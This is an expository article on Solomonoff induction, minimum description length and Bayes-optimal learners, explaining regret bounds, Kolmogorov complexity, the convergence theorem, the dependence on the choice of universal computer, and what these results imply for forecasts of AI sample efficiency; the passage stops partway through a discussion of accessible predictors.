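# Solomonoff induction, minimum description length and Bayes-optimal learners as limits on sample efficiency

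## What an ideal learner is and what kind of limit it can set

An ideal learner is a mathematical rule for learning from data, defined without regard to whether any computer could run it. Solomonoff induction, the most general such rule, predicts by averaging over all computer programs. Minimum description length picks the model that gives the shortest total description of model and data, and a Bayes-optimal learner has the lowest expected loss when problems come from a stated prior distribution. Mathematicians study these rules partly because they can prove how much data each one needs, which is seldom possible for a large neural network. Sample efficiency means how few examples a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance, and these proofs bear on how few any learner could need.

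Forecasters of AI progress have taken up the question because they disagree about whether data will run short. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up through better software alone. They list data as one of the frictions, citing a projection that after 2028 the internet will not add new data fast enough to sustain even today's pace of improvement. A system can practise mathematics or programming on problems with checkable answers, but in biology it might have to wait for slow and costly feedback from the real world.

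*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) argues that automated researchers would get round the shortage of data by inventing a learning algorithm that needs far less of it. Its evidence that such an algorithm can exist is the human brain, because today's language models learn from roughly five to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more tokens, or word fragments, than a person ever processes. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* is more cautious and holds that AI will probably need new paradigms to become that efficient. The human comparison doesn't establish the minimum amount of data a learner needs. It leaves out what evolution built into the brain, and Forethought itself sees many ways in which training could beat human efficiency. Finding the minimum requires theorems about all possible learners.

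### Log loss, codes and regret

Such theorems need a common form for learning problems. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that sequence prediction can be that form, because classification, regression and other inductive problems can be restated as predicting what comes next. The data come from a source, written μ (mu), which is a possibly random process such as a biased coin or a person typing. A predictor sees the symbols so far and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol.

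Log loss scores the predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, ten bits if it was 1/1,024, and zero if it was 1. Since probabilities multiply along a sequence and logarithms turn products into sums, the total log loss on a sequence x is log(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the probability that the predictor ν (nu) gave to the whole of x.

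The bits in this score are the same bits that a file takes up on a disk. Suppose a source emits four letters, and a sender transmits them with the following codewords.

| Letter | Probability p | Codeword | Length in bits, equal to log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream 0101100 in only one way, into A, B, C, A. The code uses an average of 1.75 bits a letter, compared with 2 bits for a code that ignores the probabilities. Code lengths can also be converted into probabilities. A fraction 2^(−L) of all possible bit streams start with a given codeword of length L. No stream starts with two different codewords, so these fractions add up to at most 1 and can be read as probabilities. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression,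 and Meta-Complexity*, state that accurate probabilities yield short descriptions of likely data and that valid code lengths amount to probability assignments. Where log(1/p) is not a whole number, the sender has to round up, but coding the whole message at once requires rounding only once.

Some of the loss is unavoidable. A predictor that uses the exact probabilities in the table loses 1.75 bits per letter on average. This is called the Shannon entropy of the source, and no predictor can have a lower average loss. A predictor that gives each letter probability 1/4 loses 2 bits every time, so after 1,000 letters it has lost about 250 bits more than necessary. This excess is its regret. In general, regret is a predictor's total log loss minus that of a comparison predictor on the same data. The comparison may be the source itself or any rival method. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026),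 in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, want low regret against every method that people could plausibly use, but are not concerned about doing worse than a clairvoyant method that no one could implement.

### The price of not knowing which predictor is right

A learner that starts with several candidate predictors and no knowledge of which is best can average them. Give each candidate νᵢ a positive prior weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and define the Bayes mixture ξ (xi) as

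ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + … + wₙνₙ(x).

To predict the next symbol, the mixture averages the candidates' predictions, and each candidate counts in proportion to wᵢνᵢ(x), its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data so far. Candidates that predicted badly fade out. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ wⱼνⱼ(x), for every candidate j.

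Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality and gives

log(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/νⱼ(x)) + log(1/wⱼ).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is candidate j's. The mixture's regret against candidate j is therefore at most log(1/wⱼ). This bound holds for every sequence, random or not, and does not depend on the sequence's length.

A mixture of 1,024 equally weighted predictors loses at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits more than the best of them, however long the data run. Over a million symbols, that is at most 0.00001 bit per symbol. If one of the predictors always gives probability 1 to what follows, the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the true outcome a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most ten times. The bound grows slowly with the number of predictors. It is 20 bits for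 about a million predictors (2^20), and each doubling adds one more bit.

The bound limits the learner's total regret but not when that regret occurs. Two candidates may agree on the first million symbols and differ afterwards, and no learner can tell them apart before then. Low regret also means little if every candidate is bad. The bound can be worthless even when a perfect candidate is on the list, as a small example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows. Consider functions that take a number from 0 to 18 and return a number from 0 to 18, and suppose the learner has seen f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Exactly 19^16 functions fit these observations, and for each possible value of f(0), exactly 19^15 of them return it. A learner that weights all functions equally therefore gives every value of f(0) probability 1/19, as it did before it saw anything. The mixture inequality still holds, but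 with 19^19 functions on the list it only limits regret to about 81 bits, which is the number needed to write out all nineteen values without learning.

The remedy is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. If the learner considers only straight lines (in arithmetic that wraps around at 19), the list shrinks to 361 functions, and identifying one of them takes about 8.5 bits. Two observations are then enough to determine the function, and f(0) must be 0. But Ebtekar and colleagues also construct a family of 361 cubic functions that fits the same three observations equally well and gives f(0) = 9. Identifying a function in this family also takes about 8.5 bits. Which family leads to faster learning depends on the true function, which the three observations are not enough to determine. Any guarantee of learning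 from few examples depends on an assumption of this kind about the source of the data.

### Kolmogorov complexity

One popular bias is a preference for explanations that are short to state. We can make "short" exact by choosing a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer given a suitable program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on that computer.

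A short program can print a million-bit string made of 01 repeated 500,000 times. It needs only an instruction to repeat, the pattern and the number 500,000, which takes 19 bits, so K is perhaps a few hundred bits on an ordinary machine. A string that records a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so a program can hardly do better than to contain the string. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^c of the strings of length n have such a short program. With c = 20, the chance that the coin tosses have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string is below one in a million.

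Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity (K) both measure information in bits, but Goldberg and colleagues stress that entropy is a property of a probability distribution, whereas K is a property of an individual string and requires no source. The first million binary digits of π would pass many statistical tests for coin tosses, but a short program can print them. A serious practical problem with K is that no algorithm can compute it for every string. Any compression program gives an upper bound on K, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the string, but a shorter program may remain undiscovered. Solomonoff induction uses program length to set the weights in a Bayes mixture over all programs, which yields a bound on its total prediction error.

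### Bounds that promise and bounds that forbid

The mixture inequality is a sufficiency bound, a theorem that some learner succeeds with a given amount of data. A necessity bound is a theorem that every learner, or every learner of a stated kind, needs at least a given number of examples. Analysing one successful learner is enough to prove sufficiency, but a proof of necessity also has to cover learners that nobody has thought of yet.

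Counting can sometimes show how many examples any learner needs. Suppose a learner must identify the true rule among 1,024 equally likely yes-or-no rules after seeing some labelled examples. Nine labels have at most 512 possible sequences, so any learner can name at most 512 different rules and is right at most half the time. More computing power does not change this limit. If each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels are enough to identify the rule, so the lower and upper bounds on the number of labels needed are equal for that family.

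They can also be far apart. Suppose each of the 1,024 rules gives "yes" on a single input of its own and "no" everywhere else. A learner that tries the inputs one after another needs about 512 examples on average to identify the rule, although the counting argument gives a minimum of only ten. The regret bound of 10 bits still holds, and the mixture loses only one bit over the first 512 answers of "no", because before seeing any examples it gives "no" a probability of more than 99.9 per cent on each input. Whether this family of rules is easy or hard to learn therefore depends on the performance required, so the definition of sample efficiency has to include it.

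Forecasters want to use such theorems to estimate software headroom, which is how much better AI could become through better algorithms and data use on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes network architectures, training methods, data and the scaffolding around a model among the possible sources of improvement. Suppose a system needs a million examples to learn some task. A sufficiency bound proving that another learner can manage with a thousand, under assumptions that the task satisfies, would show that a thousandfold saving is possible, but it would not rule out a learner that manages with ten. Only a necessity bound could limit the saving. For example, a proof that every learner needs at least a hundred examples would cap it at ten-thousandfold, or four orders of magnitude. A sufficiency bound of two million examples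 would be no use to the forecaster, because the existing system already needs fewer.

In this debate, the human brain serves as a sufficiency bound based on observation rather than proof. It suggests that large reductions in data are possible but sets no limit on their size. Published estimates of total headroom, such as the roughly 12 orders of magnitude in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), also start from human learning and add a judgement about how far one could improve on it.

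### Saving examples and saving computation

That figure is in units of effective compute, and saving computation is different from saving examples. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual measure of software progress as the factor by which an innovation reduces the computation needed to train a model to a fixed capability. Making the same training run execute twice as fast counts as a twofold gain under that measure, even though the model is still trained on all the same tokens. The Bayes mixture, by contrast, wastes very little data, but in its plain form it has to run all 1,024 predictors on every symbol. With 2^100 predictors, the regret bound would be only 100 bits, but the computation would be infeasible.

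Forecasters often conflate compute efficiency with sample efficiency. Forethought describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, but says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved over time. It also finds it plausible that better data account for a large part of the measured gains in compute efficiency. Past trends in training compute are therefore weak evidence about how many examples future systems will need. The distinction matters most where data are the scarce input. A laboratory that has to grow cells for each data point might use a thousand times the computation to halve the number of experiments, but a company with unlimited arithmetic practice problems would have no reason to.

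## Solomonoff induction and its bound on total prediction error

Solomonoff induction extends the Bayes mixture from a fixed list of candidates to every prediction rule that a computer program can express, however much computation the program needs. Ray Solomonoff, an early artificial intelligence researcher, devised it in 1960. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) derived the prior probability of a sequence from the lengths of the programs that print it. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he introduced what we now call Kolmogorov complexity only as an auxiliary concept for defining this probability. The 1964 paper offered few rigorous results about how well the method predicts, and Solomonoff did not publish a proof of its accuracy until 1978.

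### From coin tosses to predictions

Solomonoff induction uses a universal computer that reads its program from an input tape one bit at a time, without going back, and writes on an output tape that it cannot erase. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of the input, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. This probability is positive for every string that some program can print.

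The coin produces a particular program of length L with probability 2^(−L), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal if removing its last bit would stop it from printing x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program again for every string of meaningless bits added to its end.

Short programs dominate the sum even though the coin is equally likely to produce any string of a given length. Rathmanner and Hutter explain this by padding short programs with extra bits. If a 20-bit program prints x, then 1,024 of the roughly one billion 30-bit strings start with that program, and all of them print x because the computer never needs the last ten bits. A program that needs all 30 bits appears only once, so the 20-bit program has 1,024 times its weight.

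Solomonoff induction predicts that the next symbol will be a 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where M(x1) is the probability of x followed by a 1. If only two programs have printed x so far, a 20-bit program that continues with a 1 and a 30-bit program that continues with a 0, the probability of a 1 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. If a 0 appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one determines all further predictions. In reality, infinitely many programs contribute to M, and no algorithm can calculate it exactly.

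M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x) because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Solomonoff therefore divided M(x1) by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of by M(x), so that the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. This can only raise the predicted probability of the bit that occurs, so any upper bound on the log loss of M also holds for the normalised version.

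Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, arrived at nearly the same predictor in 1970 by starting with probability distributions instead of programs. He formed a Bayes mixture of all semi-computable distributions, those whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below, possibly without a computable bound on the error. Each distribution ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of its shortest description. Levin's mixture and M agree up to a constant factor.

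Deterministic programs can stand in for random sources because a program can keep reading coin tosses after its instructions have ended and use them as random numbers. For example, to imitate a coin with a 3/4 chance of showing 1, a program can read two bits for each symbol and print 0 only if both are 0.

### The convergence theorem

The same observation gives the inequality on which the whole theory rests. Let μ be a computable source, meaning that an algorithm can calculate its probabilities to any precision. With probability 2^(−K(μ)), the first K(μ) coin tosses happen to spell out the shortest description of μ. The computer can then use the remaining tosses to sample from μ, and its output begins with x with probability μ(x). Other programs can only add to the total, so, up to a constant factor for the sampling routine,

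M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

This is the mixture inequality again, with weight 2^(−K(μ)) in place of 1/1,024. Taking negative logarithms in base 2 gives

log(1/M(x)) ≤ log(1/μ(x)) + K(μ),

up to an additive constant. The total log-loss regret of Solomonoff induction against the source is therefore at most about K(μ) bits, for every sequence and at every length. The constant, like K itself, depends on the choice of universal computer.

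The derivation still holds if μ is replaced by any computable predictor, even one that is not the true source. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* gives the example of an exact copy of the reader, which is in the mixture with a very low weight because a person takes so many bits to describe. The theorem can also help when the source is not computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a coin whose bias is a number that no program can calculate. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a 1 as (number of 1s + 1)/(number of tosses + 2), can be written as a short program and still learns the bias. M's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length of that program, so M learns the bias too.

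Low regret is not quite the same as accurate probabilities. Solomonoff recalls in *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning* that he looked for a proof of accuracy for years. He found the way to one when a journal asked him in 1968 to review a paper by David Willis. Willis had shown that the ratio of the correct to the estimated probability approaches one on average, but individual estimates could still be far off. Solomonoff improved this to a bound on the squared errors, which he called the convergence theorem.

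The proof takes three steps from the regret bound. Suppose that at some point the source gives probability y to a 1 and M gives it z. The average regret at that step, in natural logarithms, is

d = y ln(y/z) + (1−y) ln((1−y)/(1−z)),

which statisticians call relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and its expected sum over all steps equals the expected total regret, so this sum is at most K(μ) ln 2. (The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits into natural units.) A standard inequality then states that 2(y−z)² ≤ d. For y = 0.7 and z = 0.6, for instance, the left side is 0.02 and the right side about 0.0216. Adding up over all steps gives

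expected sum of (y−z)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

The bound is the same for a thousand symbols as for a trillion.

Published versions of the theorem have different constants, mostly because they measure error differently. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, counts the squared error in the probability of a 1, as above. Rathmanner and Hutter add the squared errors for all possible symbols and get a bound of K(μ) ln 2, twice Solomonoff's. For a binary sequence, the two bounds are equivalent. If a predictor gives a 1 a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, it also gives a 0 a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.3, so the squared error is 0.01 by Solomonoff's measure and 0.02 by Rathmanner and Hutter's. Solomonoff also reports that Peter Gács proved the theorem for M without normalisation, but with a much larger constant.

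### A source that takes 1,000 bits to describe

A description of 1,000 bits is about as long as 125 letters of plain text. If the shortest description of the source has this length, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff induction add up to at most 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347, ignoring the additive constant. Averaged over a million symbols, that is at most 0.00035 per symbol, or a typical error of less than two percentage points in the predicted probability.

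The total also limits how often large errors can occur. Hutter points out in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that if the expected squared errors sum to c, the expected number of errors larger than ε is at most c/ε². For the 1,000-bit source, the predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 34,700 steps on average, however long the sequence. The chance of more than ten times that many such errors is below 10 per cent.

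The counting argument for the mixture of 1,024 predictors also applies to a deterministic source, which can produce only one sequence. M's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits, and each wrong guess adds at least one bit to that total. A learner that always guesses the symbol to which M assigns the higher probability therefore makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends.

Some sources come close to this limit. Imagine a sequence that starts with the results of about 1,000 fair coin tosses, followed by zeros forever. Its shortest description must contain the tosses, which are almost certainly incompressible. M can do little better than assign each result a probability of about one half, so it loses about 1,000 bits, makes about 500 wrong guesses and accumulates a squared error of about 250. After that, it soon learns to predict zeros. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on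 Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the underlying reason, which is that a binary symbol can give the learner at most one bit of information about the source.

### The extra errors on a noisy source

If the source is noisy, even a predictor that knows μ will keep making errors, so what matters is how many more the learner makes. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't bound this number. Suppose that the informed predictor errs with probability 1/n² at step n and the learner with probability 1/n. The informed predictor makes a finite number of errors on average and the learner infinitely many, but the squared differences between these probabilities still have a finite sum, as the theorem requires. Hutter bounded the number of additional errors in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

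His best result compares two predictors that always guess the more probable symbol, one according to μ and the other according to normalised M. Let E be the expected number of errors of the predictor that knows μ, and let H be the expected regret in natural units, which is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The number of extra errors that the learner makes is then less than

H + √(4EH + H²).

For the 1,000-bit source, H is at most about 693. The table below gives the resulting bounds if the informed predictor is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

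| Predictions | Errors of the informed predictor | Upper bound on extra errors | Extra errors per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 17,400 | 1.7 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 167,000 | 0.17 |

The bound on extra errors grows only about tenfold when the data grows a hundredfold, so the learner's error rate converges to that of the informed predictor. No method, computable or not, makes fewer errors on average than the predictor that knows μ, so in the long run no method has a lower error rate than Solomonoff induction on a computable source. Without noise (E = 0), the formula gives a bound of 2H, or 1,386 errors, slightly looser than the bound of 1,000 from counting bits directly.

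Noise raises the bound because a small error in probability adds little log loss but can change the learner's guess. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.51 and M puts it at 0.49, the learner guesses 0 and is wrong 51 per cent of the time instead of 49. The regret from this step is less than a thousandth of a natural unit, so a limit of 693 units on total regret allows hundreds of thousands of such steps.

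Hutter illustrates the effect with a dice game. Each round, a dealer rolls one of two dice, chosen by a fixed rule that the player does not know. One die has four black faces and two white ones, and the other has four white and two black. The player pays $3 a round and receives $5 for predicting the colour correctly, so the player must be right more than 60 per cent of the time to profit. A player who knows the rule and always names the likelier colour is right two times in three and earns an average of 33 cents a round. If that player instead names each colour with the probability that the chosen die will show it, the predictions are right only five times in nine and the player loses money on average.

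A player who starts without the rule and uses Solomonoff induction to pick the likelier colour is guaranteed an expected profit after about 229 rounds for each bit of K(μ), again up to a constant. If the dealer's rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 229,000 rounds. With dice that always showed the same colour, the player would make at most 1,000 wrong guesses in total. Hutter cautions that 229 rounds per bit is only an upper bound and that the player may start to win sooner. Still, the amount of data a learner needs to do something useful depends on how noisy the data are and how narrow the margin for error is, as well as on the description length of the source.

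### When the errors can occur

Like the bound for a finite mixture, the convergence theorem does not give a step after which the errors stop. Solomonoff concludes from his theorem that the squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, but this follows only if they shrink steadily. Suppose that the squared error is 1/4 at step 100, 1/9 at step 1,000, 1/16 at step 10,000 and so on, and zero at all other steps. The sum stays below 1, although the squared error at step 10,000 is 625 times larger than 1/n. Rathmanner and Hutter are more careful. They claim only that, for deterministic sources, the probability of a wrong symbol at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

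Such a late error occurs with a source that prints 982,093 zeros and then ones forever. After n zeros, M gives a 1 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. Most numbers of this size take about 20 bits or more to describe, so M gives the switch a probability of about one in a million and incurs a loss of about 20 bits when it happens. A round number has a shorter description, so M gives a change after exactly 1,000,000 zeros a higher probability than a change after 982,093. The theorem still holds because any description of the source has to include the number 982,093, which adds about the same 20 bits to K(μ).

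Solomonoff gives the example of someone who asks a system questions about algebra until it makes few errors, then suddenly switches to linguistics. The system will do badly at first, but the bound allows for the new errors because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer description, and so a larger K(μ), than one that can answer only algebra questions. This defence is sound, but it limits what a user can learn from the theorem. Good results so far are compatible with a short description of the source and with a long one whose second half has not yet affected the data, and the user cannot know which is true.

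Chernov and colleagues ask how many errors remain once the learner has seen some data. One would hope that the bound falls from K(μ) to K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program that produces μ when it has the past data x as an input. This is nearly right. They prove that, after l symbols, the expected sum of future squared errors (over all possible symbols) is at most

(K(μ|x) + K(l)) ln 2,

plus a constant.

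The new bound can be far smaller than the original one. For example, suppose a sequence repeats a single image of 512 × 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, and each symbol is a whole image. If the image is random, describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, so the original theorem allows for millions of errors. But once x contains one copy of the image, K(μ|x) is close to zero, because a short program can copy the image from x and repeat it. The new bound therefore allows only a small constant number of errors after the first image. M's total log loss is still about 6.3 million bits, nearly all of it from the first image.

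Chernov and colleagues show that the extra term K(l) is unavoidable in general. In the example of the zeros and ones, suppose we stop just before the switch. Anyone told that the switch comes next can work out the whole source by counting the zeros, so K(μ|x) is very small. The learner lacks this information and is about to lose some 20 bits. The term K(l) accounts for the missing information about when the switch comes.

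Chernov and colleagues have a second bound, which does not grow with the length of the data when the past data are typical of the source. It replaces K(l) with a term that measures how unusual the past data are for the source, and K(μ|x) with a stricter measure in which a program cannot use the point where the data stop. For a sequence that repeats a block of n zeros followed by a 1, this lowers the bound after the first block from about K(n) to about K(K(n)). When n is near a million, that is a drop from 20-odd bits to a handful. All these bounds leave out constants of unknown size, which could easily be larger than a saving this small. A more serious limitation is that K(μ|x) depends on the source, which the learner is trying to discover, so a user cannot calculate from the data how many errors are still to come.

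The guarantee also requires the learner to see each symbol after predicting it. Chernov and colleagues consider a version of the image example in which the learner never sees the picture and is told only whether its guess was right. It may then have to try every possible image, which could take about 2^(6.3 million) guesses instead of one. Practical tasks whose only feedback is success or failure can be closer to this case than to sequence prediction.

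### An upper limit for one learner

The convergence theorem gives only an upper bound, so another learner could lose far fewer than K(μ) bits. Suppose an engineer knows that the source is one of 1,024 machines, each with a shortest description of 1,000 bits. An equally weighted mixture of the machines has a regret of at most 10 bits, while the guarantee for Solomonoff induction is 1,000 bits. A learner that starts with the correct μ has no regret. These learners need less data because they start with most of the information about the source.

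Hutter's paper on general loss functions proves that the error bounds for Bayes mixtures are tight for some families of sources, so no one can improve them in general. This does not make K(μ) a lower bound for any particular source, even for Solomonoff induction. The repeated image has a K(μ) of 6.3 million bits, but the learner needs to see it only once or a few times before it predicts the remaining copies correctly.

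## How the bound depends on language, prior and background knowledge

The choice of universal computer can give a learner the same kind of head start as the engineer's inside knowledge. If a programming language had a built-in command for the repeated image, one short instruction would describe a source that takes 6.3 million bits to describe in an ordinary language. The bound of K(μ) bits therefore means little until the computer used to define K is specified.

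### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal computers. Since U can imitate any other computer, it has an interpreter, a program that reads a program written for V and carries it out. Let c be the length in bits of the shortest interpreter. Putting this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for an object x makes a program for U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, for every x.

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two computers but not on x, and a similar constant applies when the computers are swapped. The argument also works for prediction, because random coin tosses produce the interpreter with probability 2^(−c). A learner that uses U therefore loses at most c bits more than one that uses V, on any sequence. In this sense, compression and prediction work for any choice of universal computer (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

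Averaged over an infinite sequence, c bits add nothing, but on limited data they can outweigh everything else. Suppose the interpreter takes 4,000 bits (500 bytes), which is a made-up but modest figure for such a program. The table applies the bounds for Solomonoff induction to a source that V can describe in 1,000 bits, leaving out the other constants.

| Upper bound | Learner using V | Learner using U |
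|---|---|---|
| Description length of the source, in bits | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong guesses, if the source is deterministic | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected sum of squared errors | 347 | 1,733 |
| Rounds of the dice game before a profit is certain on average | 229,000 | 1,145,000 |

The source is the same in both columns. If the source took a billion bits to describe, the interpreter would add only 0.0004 per cent. The choice of language therefore matters most for simple sources, which an efficient learner should be able to learn from a few examples.

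The constant c can also be arbitrarily large. For any string x, we can define V to print x if its program starts with a 0, and otherwise to pass the rest of the program to U. V is universal, it describes x in one bit, and every other description is only one bit longer than on U. If x is a record of a million coin tosses, any interpreter for V has to contain the record, so c is about a million. Someone who knew the data in advance could therefore pick a universal computer that predicts them almost perfectly.

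### Universal computers that learn badly

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some choices of universal computer can make AIXI a terrible learner. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to predict the consequences of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. One of the paper's universal computers reads m extra bits before each program and flips the agent's first m actions wherever these bits are 1. Random bits are as likely to flip an action as not, so for the first m steps all actions have the same expected consequences and AIXI has no basis for choosing between them.

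A computer that flips outputs instead of actions harms a predictor about as much. It reads m bits, runs the rest of its input as a program for U, and flips each of the first m output symbols whose corresponding bit is 1. All strings of the same length, up to m symbols, then have equal probability. If m is one million, the learner gives 0 and 1 equal probability in each of its first million predictions, even if it sees only zeros. It loses a million bits on a sequence that a program of a few instructions can generate on U. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because a program for U needs a million extra bits, all zeros, to run on the new computer without flipping. Leike and Hutter regard such computers as unnatural because even their shortest programs are longer than m bits. They also point out that the bound on Solomonoff induction does not guarantee fewer than m errors in the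 first m predictions when the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits.

A universal mixture can also be distorted more mildly, without such a strange machine. Leike and Hutter prove that if ξ is a universal mixture, so is 0.999ρ + 0.001ξ, for any semi-computable predictor ρ. Suppose ρ assigns probability 1 to the data being 100 zeros followed by ones forever. After 100 zeros, the new mixture gives a probability above 99.9 per cent that the next bit is a 1, although most people would expect another zero. If a zero comes instead, ρ's weight in the mixture falls to zero. Over the whole sequence, the new mixture's log loss exceeds ξ's by at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits.

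A predictor recovers from a bad prior because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent may never see the evidence that would correct its prior. The paper's "dogmatic" prior gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows an arbitrary policy, but withholds all reward forever once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent expects the policy to earn more than a small amount ε, it never departs, so it never learns that departing wouldn't end its rewards. For ε = 0.001, the computer that defines this prior needs only ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. A small bound on prediction errors therefore doesn't guarantee that a system that chooses its own experiments will learn what it needs.

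Nobody has found a neutral choice of universal computer. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only computers that have short interpreters to and from a standard reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to choosing the reference machine.

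### No Free Lunch, even from experience

Ebtekar and colleagues use a counting argument to show that experience alone cannot choose the prior. In their example of functions on the numbers 0 to 18, three observations leave all 19 values of f(0) equally common among the functions that fit. In general, if a function takes n inputs to k possible outputs, m observations leave k^(n−m) candidates, and each output at an unseen input occurs in exactly k^(n−m−1) of them. Averaged over all candidates, every learning rule therefore does no better than chance on unseen inputs. Results of this type are called No Free Lunch theorems.

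Testing on held-out data does not avoid this counting argument. Suppose a learner picks a random function that fits the three observations and tests it on two more inputs. The function passes with probability 1/361, so the learner needs 361 attempts on average to find one that fits all five known values. That function still has only a 1/19 chance of being right at each of the other 14 inputs.

Past problems don't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues number each of the 19^19 (about 2 × 10^24) functions in the example. A series of learning problems then becomes a single large function that maps each problem's position in the series to the number of its solution. The same counting argument applies to this function. Among the large functions that fit a thousand problems whose solution was f(x) = x, each of the 19^19 functions is still equally common as the solution to the next problem. Learning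 how to learn therefore needs a bias of its own.

Evolution also depends on a prior. In a toy version, each creature computes one function and survives the day only if the function returns that day's input unchanged. Suppose the original population holds all functions in equal numbers. Inputs of 4, 8 and 11 on the first three days leave one creature in 6,859, and only one in 19 of these survivors lives through the fourth day, the same rate as on the first. Selection improves this rate only if some functions were more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think that this was so in nature, because molecules that combine at random form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones.

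The theorem limits actual learners less than it may appear to. Giving all functions equal weight is also an assumption about the world, and a pessimistic one, since almost all of the 19^19 functions have no pattern to learn. The count does show that a learner needs some bias to learn from data, and that this bias cannot come from the data itself.

### Giving the learner everything already known

Ebtekar and colleagues answer by giving up the search for an absolute measure of simplicity. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they ask which predictors are accessible, meaning that someone could obtain them in practice. They measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. The text of *Hamlet* is more than a million bits long, but a reader who owns a copy can point to it with the 14 characters "Text of Hamlet", which take up 112 bits.

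To make this exact, the paper gives the universal computer U a second input tape, q, which holds all the information that already exists, such as the contents of the web, software libraries, data sets and trained models. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q produces output that begins with x. Ordinary Solomonoff induction is the special case in which q is blank. The second tape removes much of the trouble with interpreters, because it can hold interpreters for all the languages in use. In the paper's encoding, the thousandth item on a list has a 19-bit index, so if the 4,000-bit interpreter were that item, a program would need only 19 bits, plus a fixed number for the lookup, to use it.

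Now take a rival predictor whose complete code, with any data and network weights built into it, is p. If someone copied p onto the tape next to q, Solomonoff induction might predict x better. The saving in log loss is

MI^q(p : x) = log(1/M^q(x)) − log(1/M^{p,q}(x)),

which the paper calls the algorithmic mutual information between p and x, relative to q. Its main theorem is that, for every sequence x,

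(loss of M^q) − (loss of the rival) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant.

The proof uses a learner with both p and q on its tape. This learner can run p, and the instruction to do so has a fixed length, so the learner loses at most a constant more than the rival. The rival's lead over M^q is therefore at most a constant greater than this learner's lead over M^q, which is MI^q(p : x) by definition.

Three examples of rival predictors illustrate the bound. The first has the answers to a test built into its code. These answers are 10,000 unpredictable bits that appear nowhere on q, so its lead can be as large as 10,000 bits. The second is a public language model with 100 billion bits of weights. Because the weights are already on q, the model's lead can be hardly more than the number of bits needed to locate them there. The third contains billions of random digits unrelated to x, so its lead must also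 be small. A bound based on the length of the rival's code would allow leads of billions of bits for the language model on a blank tape and for the random digits on any tape.

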